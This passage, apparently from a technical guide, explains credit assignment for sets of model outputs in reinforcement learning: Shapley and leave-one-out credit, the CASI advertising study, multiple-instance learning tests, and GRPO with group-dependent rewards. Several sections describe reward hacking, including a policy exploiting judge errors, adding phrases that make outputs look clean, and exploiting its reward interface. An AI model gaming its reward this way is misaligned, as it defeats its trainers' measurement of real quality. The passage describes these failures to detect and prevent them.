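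They also warn that rewards can add up to the team's total and still mislead. In an example from *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011), two routers each have one packet to send. A shared link costs 1 if one packet uses it and 8 if both do. Each router also has a second link that costs 2. Each expects the shared link to cost 1, so both choose it. The total cost is 8, twice what it would be if both had used their second links.

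Difference rewards usually need a simulator and a sensible default action. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) avoids both by training a network to predict the team's future reward for any combination of actions. An agent's advantage is the prediction for what the team did minus a *counterfactual baseline*, which is the average prediction over the actions that agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In StarCraft battles, the method clearly beat similar methods without the baseline.

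A counterfactual baseline can penalise a copy, such as A′ among the three drafts. Suppose the policy, sampling a replacement for A′, would give refund advice 70% of the time, repair advice 10% and a new point 20%. With A and B fixed, the set would score 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 on average. The actual set scores 2, so A′ gets 2 − 2.2 = −0.2, whereas leave-one-out would give it 0. By the same calculation, B gets 2 − 1.3 = 0.7.

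### When one draft influences the next

The proof that leave-one-out credit gives an unbiased gradient assumes the samples are independent. When the policy writes several drafts in one output, later drafts depend on earlier ones, so the credit can push the policy in the wrong direction.

Suppose the policy can start with draft X or draft Y. X is worth 1 and leads to a second draft worth 3, while Y is worth 2 and leads to a second draft worth 0. If a pair's value is the sum of its drafts' values, starting with X gives a pair worth 4 and starting with Y gives a pair worth 2. Leave-one-out gives X a credit of 4 − 3 = 1 and Y a credit of 2 − 0 = 2, so the update favours the worse start. Scoring each draft alone and using the Shapley value also give credits of 1 and 2, because all three methods agree when values are additive. None of them credits a draft for improving the drafts after it.

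The company can still subtract anything that was settled before the policy began the draft. This gives a valid credit:

Aᵢ = f(all drafts) − f(the drafts before i)

X then gets 4 and Y gets 2. Five drafts need only five scores: one for the first draft, one for the first two, and so on. But the first draft's credit is the set's score, so it is as noisy as with broadcasting.

### Five search queries from one output

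The search advertising system that Cheng and colleagues studied has this structure, because the language model writes all five queries in one output. Their method, CASI, keeps broadcasting as the main signal and adds a limited correction based on Shapley values:

1. The policy writes five queries, and the system finds adverts for each query once and stores them.
2. For each of the 31 non-empty subsets, the system merges the stored adverts, and an evaluator that stays fixed during training estimates the subset's value.
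3. The system calculates the five Shapley values and subtracts their average.
4. It divides the results by their standard deviation across all the outputs in the training group, limits their size, and adds a fraction of them to the broadcast advantage.

Credit alone and leave-one-out each need only six scores, including one for the full set. But Cheng and colleagues prove that even together they don't determine the Shapley values when a set has four or more members. With four drafts, the two methods score the single drafts, the sets of three and the full set, but none of the pairs. If the pair AB scored 6 points higher and no other score changed, the Shapley values of A and B would each rise by 0.5 and those of C and D would each fall by 0.5. With three drafts, the two methods cover every pair, because leaving out one draft leaves a pair.

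The fourth step has to limit the credits while keeping their sum at zero. Suppose the centred credits for A, A′ and B are −1, −1 and 2 after scaling, and the limit is 1.5. Cutting only the 2 to 1.5 would make the sum −0.5 and lower the whole output's advantage. CASI instead finds the closest credits that respect the limit and sum to zero, which are −0.75, −0.75 and 1.5. If the broadcast advantage is 0.5 and the correction has weight 0.2, the drafts get 0.35, 0.35 and 0.80, which still average 0.5. An early version of CASI cut each credit separately. In one training step, this affected fewer than 3% of the credits, but in the worst case an output's credits summed to 15 instead of 0.

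To check the credits, the researchers used their auction replays for 1,200 requests, with at least three replays of every subset. In 64% of pairs, the two queries were worth less together than the sum of their separate values, and in 7% they were worth more. A full set that earns nothing can still contain useful queries. In 103 of the 330 requests with a full-set value of zero, a smaller set earned something.

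The table compares the credit rules. Agreement is the median cosine similarity with the Shapley values from the replays, where 1 means two sets of credits have identical proportions and 0 means they are unrelated. The Banzhaf rule averages a member's contribution over all subsets, weighting each subset equally.

| Credit rule | Scores per set | Agreement, training evaluator | Agreement, second evaluator | Value of new sets after training |
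|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 1 | – | – | 43.3 |
| Credit alone | 6 | 0.388 | 0.603 | 55.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 0.227 | 0.280 | – |
| Banzhaf | 31 | 0.380 | 0.598 | – |
| Shapley (CASI) | 31 | 0.424 | 0.601 | 66.7 |

CASI's lead over credit alone is small (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068), and the comparison favours CASI because the reference also uses Shapley values. With the second evaluator, which re-ranks the adverts for each subset instead of filtering one stored ranking, credit alone does just as well as CASI and needs about a fifth as many scores.

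The last column is stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues trained five policies with each of three methods and replayed the auction for 1,000 new requests. CASI beat credit alone by 11.7 points, with a confidence interval from 6.3 to 17.1. The model scored 60.3 before this training, so broadcasting and credit alone both made it worse. Broadcasting correctly follows the evaluator's score on average, so noise or errors in the evaluator may be the cause. It's unclear why a small improvement in agreement led to a large difference between the policies. The researchers didn't train a policy with leave-one-out credit.

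In a seven-day live test on 10% of traffic, the CASI policy raised the main measure of advertiser value by 3.51% over the existing production system. The test does not show that Shapley credit caused the gain, because no group of users received a policy trained with another credit rule. The researchers work for Xiaohongshu, and all of these results come from the company's own system.

### Errors on smaller sets

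A judge that usually sees complete sets may score subsets of them badly. When adding a query to one other query changed the value, CASI's training evaluator correctly predicted the direction of the change 63% of the time. When the query joined three or four others, this fell to 53% and 54%, barely above chance. Leave-one-out depends entirely on the largest sets, which helps to explain its poor agreement. The replays weren't perfectly consistent either. For a subset of requests replayed seven times each, two halves of the replays agreed on the direction of a change about 77% of the time. Adding replays made them more consistent but didn't improve the evaluator's agreement with them, so the evaluator was the main problem.

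Zhang argues that a judge's estimate of a contribution is only a proxy until someone has calibrated it against real interventions, and that those interventions must restore the same starting state. CASI meets the second requirement by reusing the stored adverts. At the support desk, the judge should see the same customer message and instructions for every subset, with only the drafts changing.

A judge's errors do no harm if they depend only on the size of the subset. If a judge gives every pair two points too many and every set of three one point too few, all the Shapley values shift equally, and subtracting the average removes the shift. This follows from the conditions on sums and on equal treatment. Errors that depend on which drafts are present don't cancel. For example, a judge who expects a refund offer in every set may penalise each subset without one, which would inflate the credit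 of drafts that offer one.

Shapley values also average out random errors, though no more efficiently than other uses of the same number of scores. Suppose each score of a subset of five drafts has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error in the difference between two drafts' credits then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points with leave-one-out and 0.58 with the Shapley value. But scoring each leave-one-out subset six times would also reduce it to 0.58, with almost the same number of scores. The benefit of scoring the smaller subsets is that it shows how drafts perform in them.

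### The cost of larger sets

Each extra draft roughly doubles the number of subsets, from 31 for five drafts to 255 for eight and more than a million for 20. A person scoring every subset of five drafts separately would have to read 80 drafts, counting repeats, so exact Shapley credit is practical only when a program or a language model does the scoring. Chen and colleagues use a program that compares stored vectors and skips wrong answers, and their whole method added 3.7 seconds to a training step of about 317 seconds.

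For larger sets, both groups of researchers suggest sampling random orders. The company adds the drafts one at a time in each order, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each draft's results. With 20 drafts, 20 orders need at most 381 scores. The estimated credits are right on average, and the credits from every order add up to the full set's score, but individual credits can be noisy. Draft A in the first example adds 0 or 1, so its estimated credit has a standard error of 0.1 after 25 orders. Following each random order with its reverse would remove this error, because A comes before A′ in exactly one of the two.

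### Why a fair split may train the wrong behaviour

Dividing a score fairly and improving a policy are different goals. Suppose the policy writes two independent drafts, and that refund advice is worth 2 points and repair advice 1 point, however often the set repeats them. Let p be the chance that a draft gives refund advice. The average credits are:

| Method | Refund draft | Repair draft | Where training leads | Average score of a pair |
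|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 − p | (1 + p) / 2 | p = 1 | 2.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 2(1 − p) | p | p = 2/3 | 2.33 |

With Shapley values, the refund draft gets more credit whenever p is below 1, so the policy ends up giving only refund advice. Leave-one-out credit leads to the best mix a single policy can achieve. The Shapley value still gives half the credit to a copy that adds nothing, which over-rewards the more valuable point.

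In other cases, giving credit for copies helps. Suppose separate policies write the two drafts. The first can give refund or repair advice, each worth 1, while the second can give refund advice or say nothing useful. If the first gives refund advice and the second says nothing useful, the set scores 1, and neither policy can raise its leave-one-out credit by changing alone. With an equal split, the second policy would get a credit of 1/2 by also giving refund advice. The first would then get more credit by switching to repair advice, and the set would score 2.

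*Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) proves that this trade-off is general when a set is worth the total value of the different things it covers. If at most two agents can cover the same thing, every stable outcome (one where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice) reaches at least two-thirds of the best possible value under an equal split, compared with at least half under leave-one-out. But leave-one-out always keeps the best outcome stable, whereas under an equal split even the best stable outcome may reach only two-thirds of the best possible value.

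For large groups, the highest possible guarantee for the worst stable outcome is about 63%, and neither the equal split nor leave-one-out achieves it. When up to ten agents can cover the same thing, the rule with the best guarantee gives two agents covering it 0.418 of its value each, compared with 0.5 under an equal split and 0 under leave-one-out. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan and Marden, 2018) notes that the equal split is the only rule of this kind whose credits always add up to the total. Training doesn't need that property. *Compensation Design* (2026) similarly finds that paying agents their marginal contributions secures a constant fraction of the best value when returns diminish, even if the payer doesn't know the agents' costs.

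Shapley values can also mislead a company that uses them to choose which drafts to keep. *Social Ranking for Feature Selection* (Gourvès, Moretti and Tamby, 2025) gives an example that applies equally well to drafts. Drafts 2 and 3 are near copies that score 7 either alone or together. Draft 1 scores 0 alone but raises the score to 10 when it joins either of them. The Shapley values are 2 for draft 1 and 4 for each of the others, so a company that kept the top two would get a set worth 7. The lexicographic rule, which ranks members by the best sets they appear in, puts draft 1 first, and keeping it with either of the others gives a set worth 10.

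## Testing the per-sample signal before and during training

A model can predict the judge's verdicts on sets almost perfectly and still do little better than guessing when it scores the individual replies. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, compared several multiple-instance models on sets of handwritten digit images. TransMIL had an AUC of 0.96 on the sets but only 0.54 on the individual images. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A company that checked only the predictions on sets would have accepted TransMIL and trained its policy on nearly random scores.

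### Synthetic sets that expose a wrong rule

In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt designed three tests of whether a model follows the "any" rule and its extension to several kinds of member. In each test, a model can fit the training data with either a correct solution or an easier, wrong one. A model that learned the wrong solution fails on the test data.

In the first test, every member is a list of 16 numbers. Ordinary members have values around 0, while bad ones have values that are either centered around 1 or more widely spread. Each flagged set contains one to four bad members. In training, every clean set and no flagged set contains a marker, a harmless member with values around −10, so a model can learn to detect either bad members or the marker. In the test sets, the marker appears in every flagged set and no clean one. A model that detects bad members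 still classifies these sets correctly, but one that relies on the marker misclassifies them. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 on the training sets and below 0.5 on the test sets.

The second test also has a marker, but a set is positive only if it contains two different kinds of member. The third test keeps this rule but has no marker. Its negative sets contain one or two members of a single kind in training and 35 to 40 in testing, so a model that only counts members will label the negative test sets positive.

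The table shows the AUC on the test sets. The first five models are well-known neural networks, and the others are for comparison.

| Model | Test 1: one bad member | Test 2: two kinds, with marker | Test 3: two kinds, new counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| MIL-Pooling (attention) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
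| Hopfield | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| mi-Net (maximum rule) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Label copying | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.180 |

Raff and Holt count all five well-known models as failing the first test. Four of them had a perfect AUC on the training sets but ranked every flagged test set below every clean one. The fifth, the Hopfield network, hardly learned the training sets (AUC 0.495), so its result doesn't show that it learned the wrong rule. The other four merge each set's members into a single summary and then apply an unrestricted layer to it, which can treat the absence of something as evidence that the set should be flagged. Held-out sets from the same source as the training data wouldn't have revealed this, because every clean set would still have contained the marker.

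Under the "any" rule, one bad reply is enough to flag a set, but one good reply isn't enough to make it clean. The rule "a set is clean if it contains the marker" swaps the two labels. An unrestricted classifier can learn either version, but a model that scores a set by its most suspicious reply can learn only the correct one.

The company can try this on its own data by swapping all the labels and training again. A maximum-rule model should then do barely better than guessing on held-out sets, since good replies occur in both kinds of set. If the model does as well as before, it is classifying each set as a whole. The check doesn't suit noisy-or, because a clean set of eight contains more good replies than a flagged one, and a noisy-or model can use that difference.

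A policy could learn to exploit a reward with this fault by adding whatever phrase makes a set look clean. Raff and Holt mention similar attacks that hide harmful content from spam and virus filters by adding harmless content.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is right, because each test can only reveal the fault it was built for. For example, label copying ignores the "any" rule by design but passes the first two tests.

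### What later work has changed

Jang and Kwon give a theoretical explanation for these results. If a model merges the members before judging them, or multiplies their features by attention weights, information about the rest of the set enters each member's score. Judging each member first and then combining the judgments avoids this. Jang and Kwon argue that when members depend on one another, attention weights should multiply the judgments instead of the features, a method called conjunctive pooling. In their experiment, conjunctive pooling and standard attention both scored 0.95 on sets, but on members conjunctive pooling scored 0.95 and standard attention scored 0.73.

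*A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* presents a model with the "any" rule built into its structure. The model passes all three tests, with AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915. It beat a popular rule-breaking model on two of six medical image collections and lost on the other four. The paper argues that rule-breaking models gain from clues they shouldn't use, and notes that many recent models still seem to have the unrestricted final layer. These comparisons cover only set verdicts, so they don't show how accurately the new model scores members.

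*Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) adds synthetic sets in which a member's neighbours help identify it. These sets resemble adjacent patches of a medical scan more than replies to unrelated customers.

The company needs to run the synthetic tests only once for each fitting method. It should then run the following five tests, in order, on every fitted signal, and reject the signal or find the cause as soon as one fails.

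### Test 1: label some replies directly

Direct labels detect a signal that recognises bad sets but not the bad replies in them. If a share e of the scores is wrong, the number of labels that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error is

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − e)

The formula gives 14 labels for an error rate of 20%, 29 for 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. It suits errors that should almost never happen, such as a top-scored reply with the wrong refund deadline.

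A usable signal will make some errors, so the company also needs to decide how many it will accept. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when most replies are good, so it is better to pair a bad reply with a good one from the same flagged set and check which scores higher. Both replies should come from the same set because a signal that only recognises flagged sets would score them alike.

Suppose the company can tolerate the wrong order in 10% of pairs but not in 25%. It collects 50 pairs and accepts the signal if at most seven are wrong. A signal with a 10% error rate then passes 88% of the time, and one with a 25% error rate passes 4.5% of the time. If the signal puts 21 of the 50 pairs in the wrong order, the company should reject it even if it predicts 95% of set verdicts correctly. With 100 pairs and a limit of 15 wrong, a signal with a 10% error rate passes 96% of the time, and one with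 a 25% error rate passes 1% of the time.

To find 50 bad replies, the judge can read each flagged set of 20 in random order until a bad reply turns up, which takes about nine replies on average. Collecting 50 pairs this way means reading about 440 replies, compared with about 1,000 if the judge reads replies at random. The company shouldn't use these labels to choose settings, or the test will make the signal look better than it is.

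### Test 2: plant good and bad replies

Planted replies show whether the signal responds to the fault itself. The company takes 100 good replies and changes only the refund deadline in each to a wrong one. It puts each altered reply into a set with seven replies that the judge has individually approved. It also makes 100 harmless edits, such as changing the greeting.

The planted bad reply should get the lowest score in nearly every set. Random scoring would put it last in 12 or 13 of the 100 sets. The signal also fails if changing the greeting shifts scores about as much as getting the deadline wrong. Planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones, so passing this test is weaker evidence about the signal than failing it.

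In a stricter version, modeled on the marker test, the company adds a harmless phrase to one reply in every clean training set, refits the model, and then adds the phrase to bad replies. If the bad replies' scores improve, the fitting method is using clues that identify a set as clean. This requires one extra training run but no new verdicts. For synthetic data, the software package *milearn* (2025) provides sets whose important members are known in advance.

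### Test 3: move a reply to another set

This test detects whether a reply's score depends on the other replies in its set. The company puts each of 20 replies into five sets, each with different other replies, and shuffles the order so that position effects don't confound the result. It then compares how much a reply's score varies across its five sets with how much scores vary between replies.

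If the signal is meant to measure fixed quality, a reply's score should vary across sets by no more than the judge's own inconsistency. A signal that gives the same reply 0.9 among good replies and 0.3 among bad ones fails this test. Broadcasting, which gives every reply its set's score, would fail badly. Replies that always appeared together in the original data also need to be scored separately, alongside different replies, because their equal scores may not indicate equal quality.

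A reward model that reads one reply at a time passes the test automatically, but its training may still have depended on how the replies were grouped into sets. To check for this, the company should reshuffle the replies into new sets, collect new verdicts, fit a second model and compare the two models' scores.

A reply's credit for variety should depend on the other replies in the set, so the test is whether it changes in the right direction when the set changes. For example, the credit should fall when a near copy of the reply is added.

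### Test 4: change the size and mix of the sets

Testing the model on new set sizes and mixtures shows whether it has learned a general rule or a pattern specific to its training sets. If 5% of replies are bad and the "any" rule holds, the judge should flag 19% of sets of four, 64% of sets of 20 and 87% of sets of 40. The company collects some verdicts at each size and for unusual mixtures, such as sets that contain only refund questions, and compares them with the model's predictions.

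When predictions and verdicts disagree, the direct labels help locate the problem. If the judge's flags on sets of the new size still follow from the labels on the replies, the error is in the model. If they don't, the judge applies a different rule to large sets, perhaps because of fatigue, and the company needs a new aggregation assumption.

### Test 5: judge the top-scored replies as sets

Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so errors among the top scores do the most damage. The company can check for these errors without training anything. It scores several thousand new replies, groups the 320 highest-scoring ones into 40 sets of eight, mixes these with 40 random sets, and gives them all to a judge who doesn't know which is which.

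If 5% of replies are bad, the judge should flag about 13 of the 40 random sets. If only 1% of the top-scored replies are bad, it should flag about three of the top-scored sets. If it flags similar numbers in both groups, the scores don't work where training will use them most. The judge should also report whether the top-scored sets are repetitive.

### Symptoms during training

A signal that passes all five tests can still fail once the policy starts to optimise it, so the company should regularly repeat Tests 1 and 5 on new replies. A reward model can also get worse during its own training. When Jia and colleagues tried the maximum rule, the model's score for locating errors improved and then collapsed.

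| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre replies gain from good company | Broadcasting, or too few sets per reply | Leave-one-out credit, or more sets with new companions | Nine judge calls instead of one for a set of eight |
| Good replies take blame for bad company | Copied flags, blame spread too evenly, or one inflated reward in the group | Re-judge the reply among approved ones, or give unreliable scores less weight | One verdict per suspect, or a second assessment of every reply |
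| Good but rare replies disappear | Subtracting the group average from rewards that depend on the group | Credit each reply with its effect on the whole group's reward | Nothing extra if the reward compares pairs; eight more calls if a judge scores whole groups of eight |
| Scores follow the date, topic or position | Clues that mark the set | Shuffle before forming sets, and keep these clues out of the score | New verdicts and another fit, often with less accurate set predictions |
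| Scores stop matching fresh labels | The policy now writes different replies | Fit the reward model again, and recompute credit at every step | New sets and verdicts each time |

Some faults look alike. More verdicts reduce the harm from mislabelled pairs, but not from a clue that marks the set. Self-reinforcing blame usually shows up as one kind of good reply that scores very low and never appears in clean sets.

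### Evidence from language-model training

The clearest recent evidence concerns rare good answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the other samples in a group, such as a bonus for being different. Suppose two replies of quality 0.8 each get a reward of 0.8 × (1 + 2d), where d is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are copies. Different replies get 2.4 each, and copies get 0.8 each. Subtracting the group average leaves 0 in both cases, as centring does for leave-one-out credits for pairs.

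In general, the correct update counts both a reply's own reward and its effect on the other replies' rewards. GRPO multiplies that effect by −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of samples in the group, because a reply that raises the others' rewards also raises the average that GRPO subtracts from its own. A bonus for pairwise differences therefore keeps only (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)) of its intended weight, which is 0 for two samples, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. If all the samples share a single score for the whole set, subtracting the average removes it.

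Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, with a reward for matching the real spread of opinion. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With eight samples, the error was 0.18, barely better than before training.

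They also rewarded quality and variety together on open-ended prompts, again with two samples. The number of different answers among ten fell from 4.3 to 2.7, and a score for the usefulness of the whole set fell from 4.0 to 3.4. But the quality of the first answer rose from 7.6 to 9.0, so training would have seemed to be going well to anyone tracking only single replies. Increasing the weight on variety made the collapse worse.

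Their remedy, Team-GRPO, gives each sample the advantage

A = R(group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without the sample)

where R is the total reward of the samples in the brackets. With two samples, the second term has no partner to compare, so the method estimates a baseline from the remaining sample and the rest of the batch. Team-GRPO reduced the survey error to 0.08. On the open-ended prompts it produced 4.6 different answers and a usefulness score of 4.6, while first-answer quality was 8.5, lower than with GRPO. In some cases the company can keep GRPO and simply raise the variety weight, by a factor of 3 with four samples or 7/3 with eight. This doesn't work with two samples, or when the reward multiplies quality by variety.

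In these runs the reward was sound and the subtraction caused the damage. A policy can also exploit errors in the reward itself, and an inflated reward for one reply raises the group average, which lowers the advantages of the others. For example, four replies that deserve rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 have advantages of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. If the worst reply exploits an error in the judge and receives 3.0, the advantages become −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 and 1.8, so the update discourages the best reply.

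*STAR-GRPO* (2026) uses a second assessment to estimate how reliable each reward is, then reduces the influence of unreliable rewards on both the baseline and the update. In one experiment, the policy was exploiting the token interface through which it received its reward, and the method stopped that reward from growing uncontrollably. In another, on medical reasoning scored with a rubric, it improved quality according to an independent judge and reduced overclaiming.

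Policies may also optimise for whichever part of a reward varies most. In a translation task, *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO improved readability without regard to whether the translation matched the original. If readability scores vary by 2 points and accuracy scores by 0.2, readability will dominate the combined advantage. To fix this, the paper normalises each reward separately before adding them. This needs no extra judging but amplifies noise in a reward that barely varies.

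The evidence on good outputs being penalised for the bad outputs in their set comes from reasoning steps. When Jia and colleagues spread the penalty more evenly by raising α, their model got worse at judging the easiest problems and better at judging the hardest ones. Spreading the penalty more evenly finds more of the errors, but it also penalises correct early steps in solutions that later go wrong.

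Features that identify the set can improve predictions about the set while making the scores of its members worse. Jang and Kwon cite earlier work in which adding position information had this effect. In their own test on synthetic web-traffic data, a measure of how well the model ranked members fell from 0.68 to 0.64 when position entered the members' scores directly, but rose to 0.73 when position affected only the attention weights. A policy trained on scores that reflect such features can amplify them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking is amplifying surface features that accompany high scores but don't cause success.

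The usual response to stale scores is to update the reward model along with the policy. Jia and colleagues see this as a promising use of their method, which needs only verdicts on final answers, but leave it to future work. To decide when an update is due, the support desk can keep its original labelled pairs and add 50 new ones at each check. If the reward model still orders the old pairs correctly but not the new ones, the policy has moved beyond the replies the reward model was trained on.
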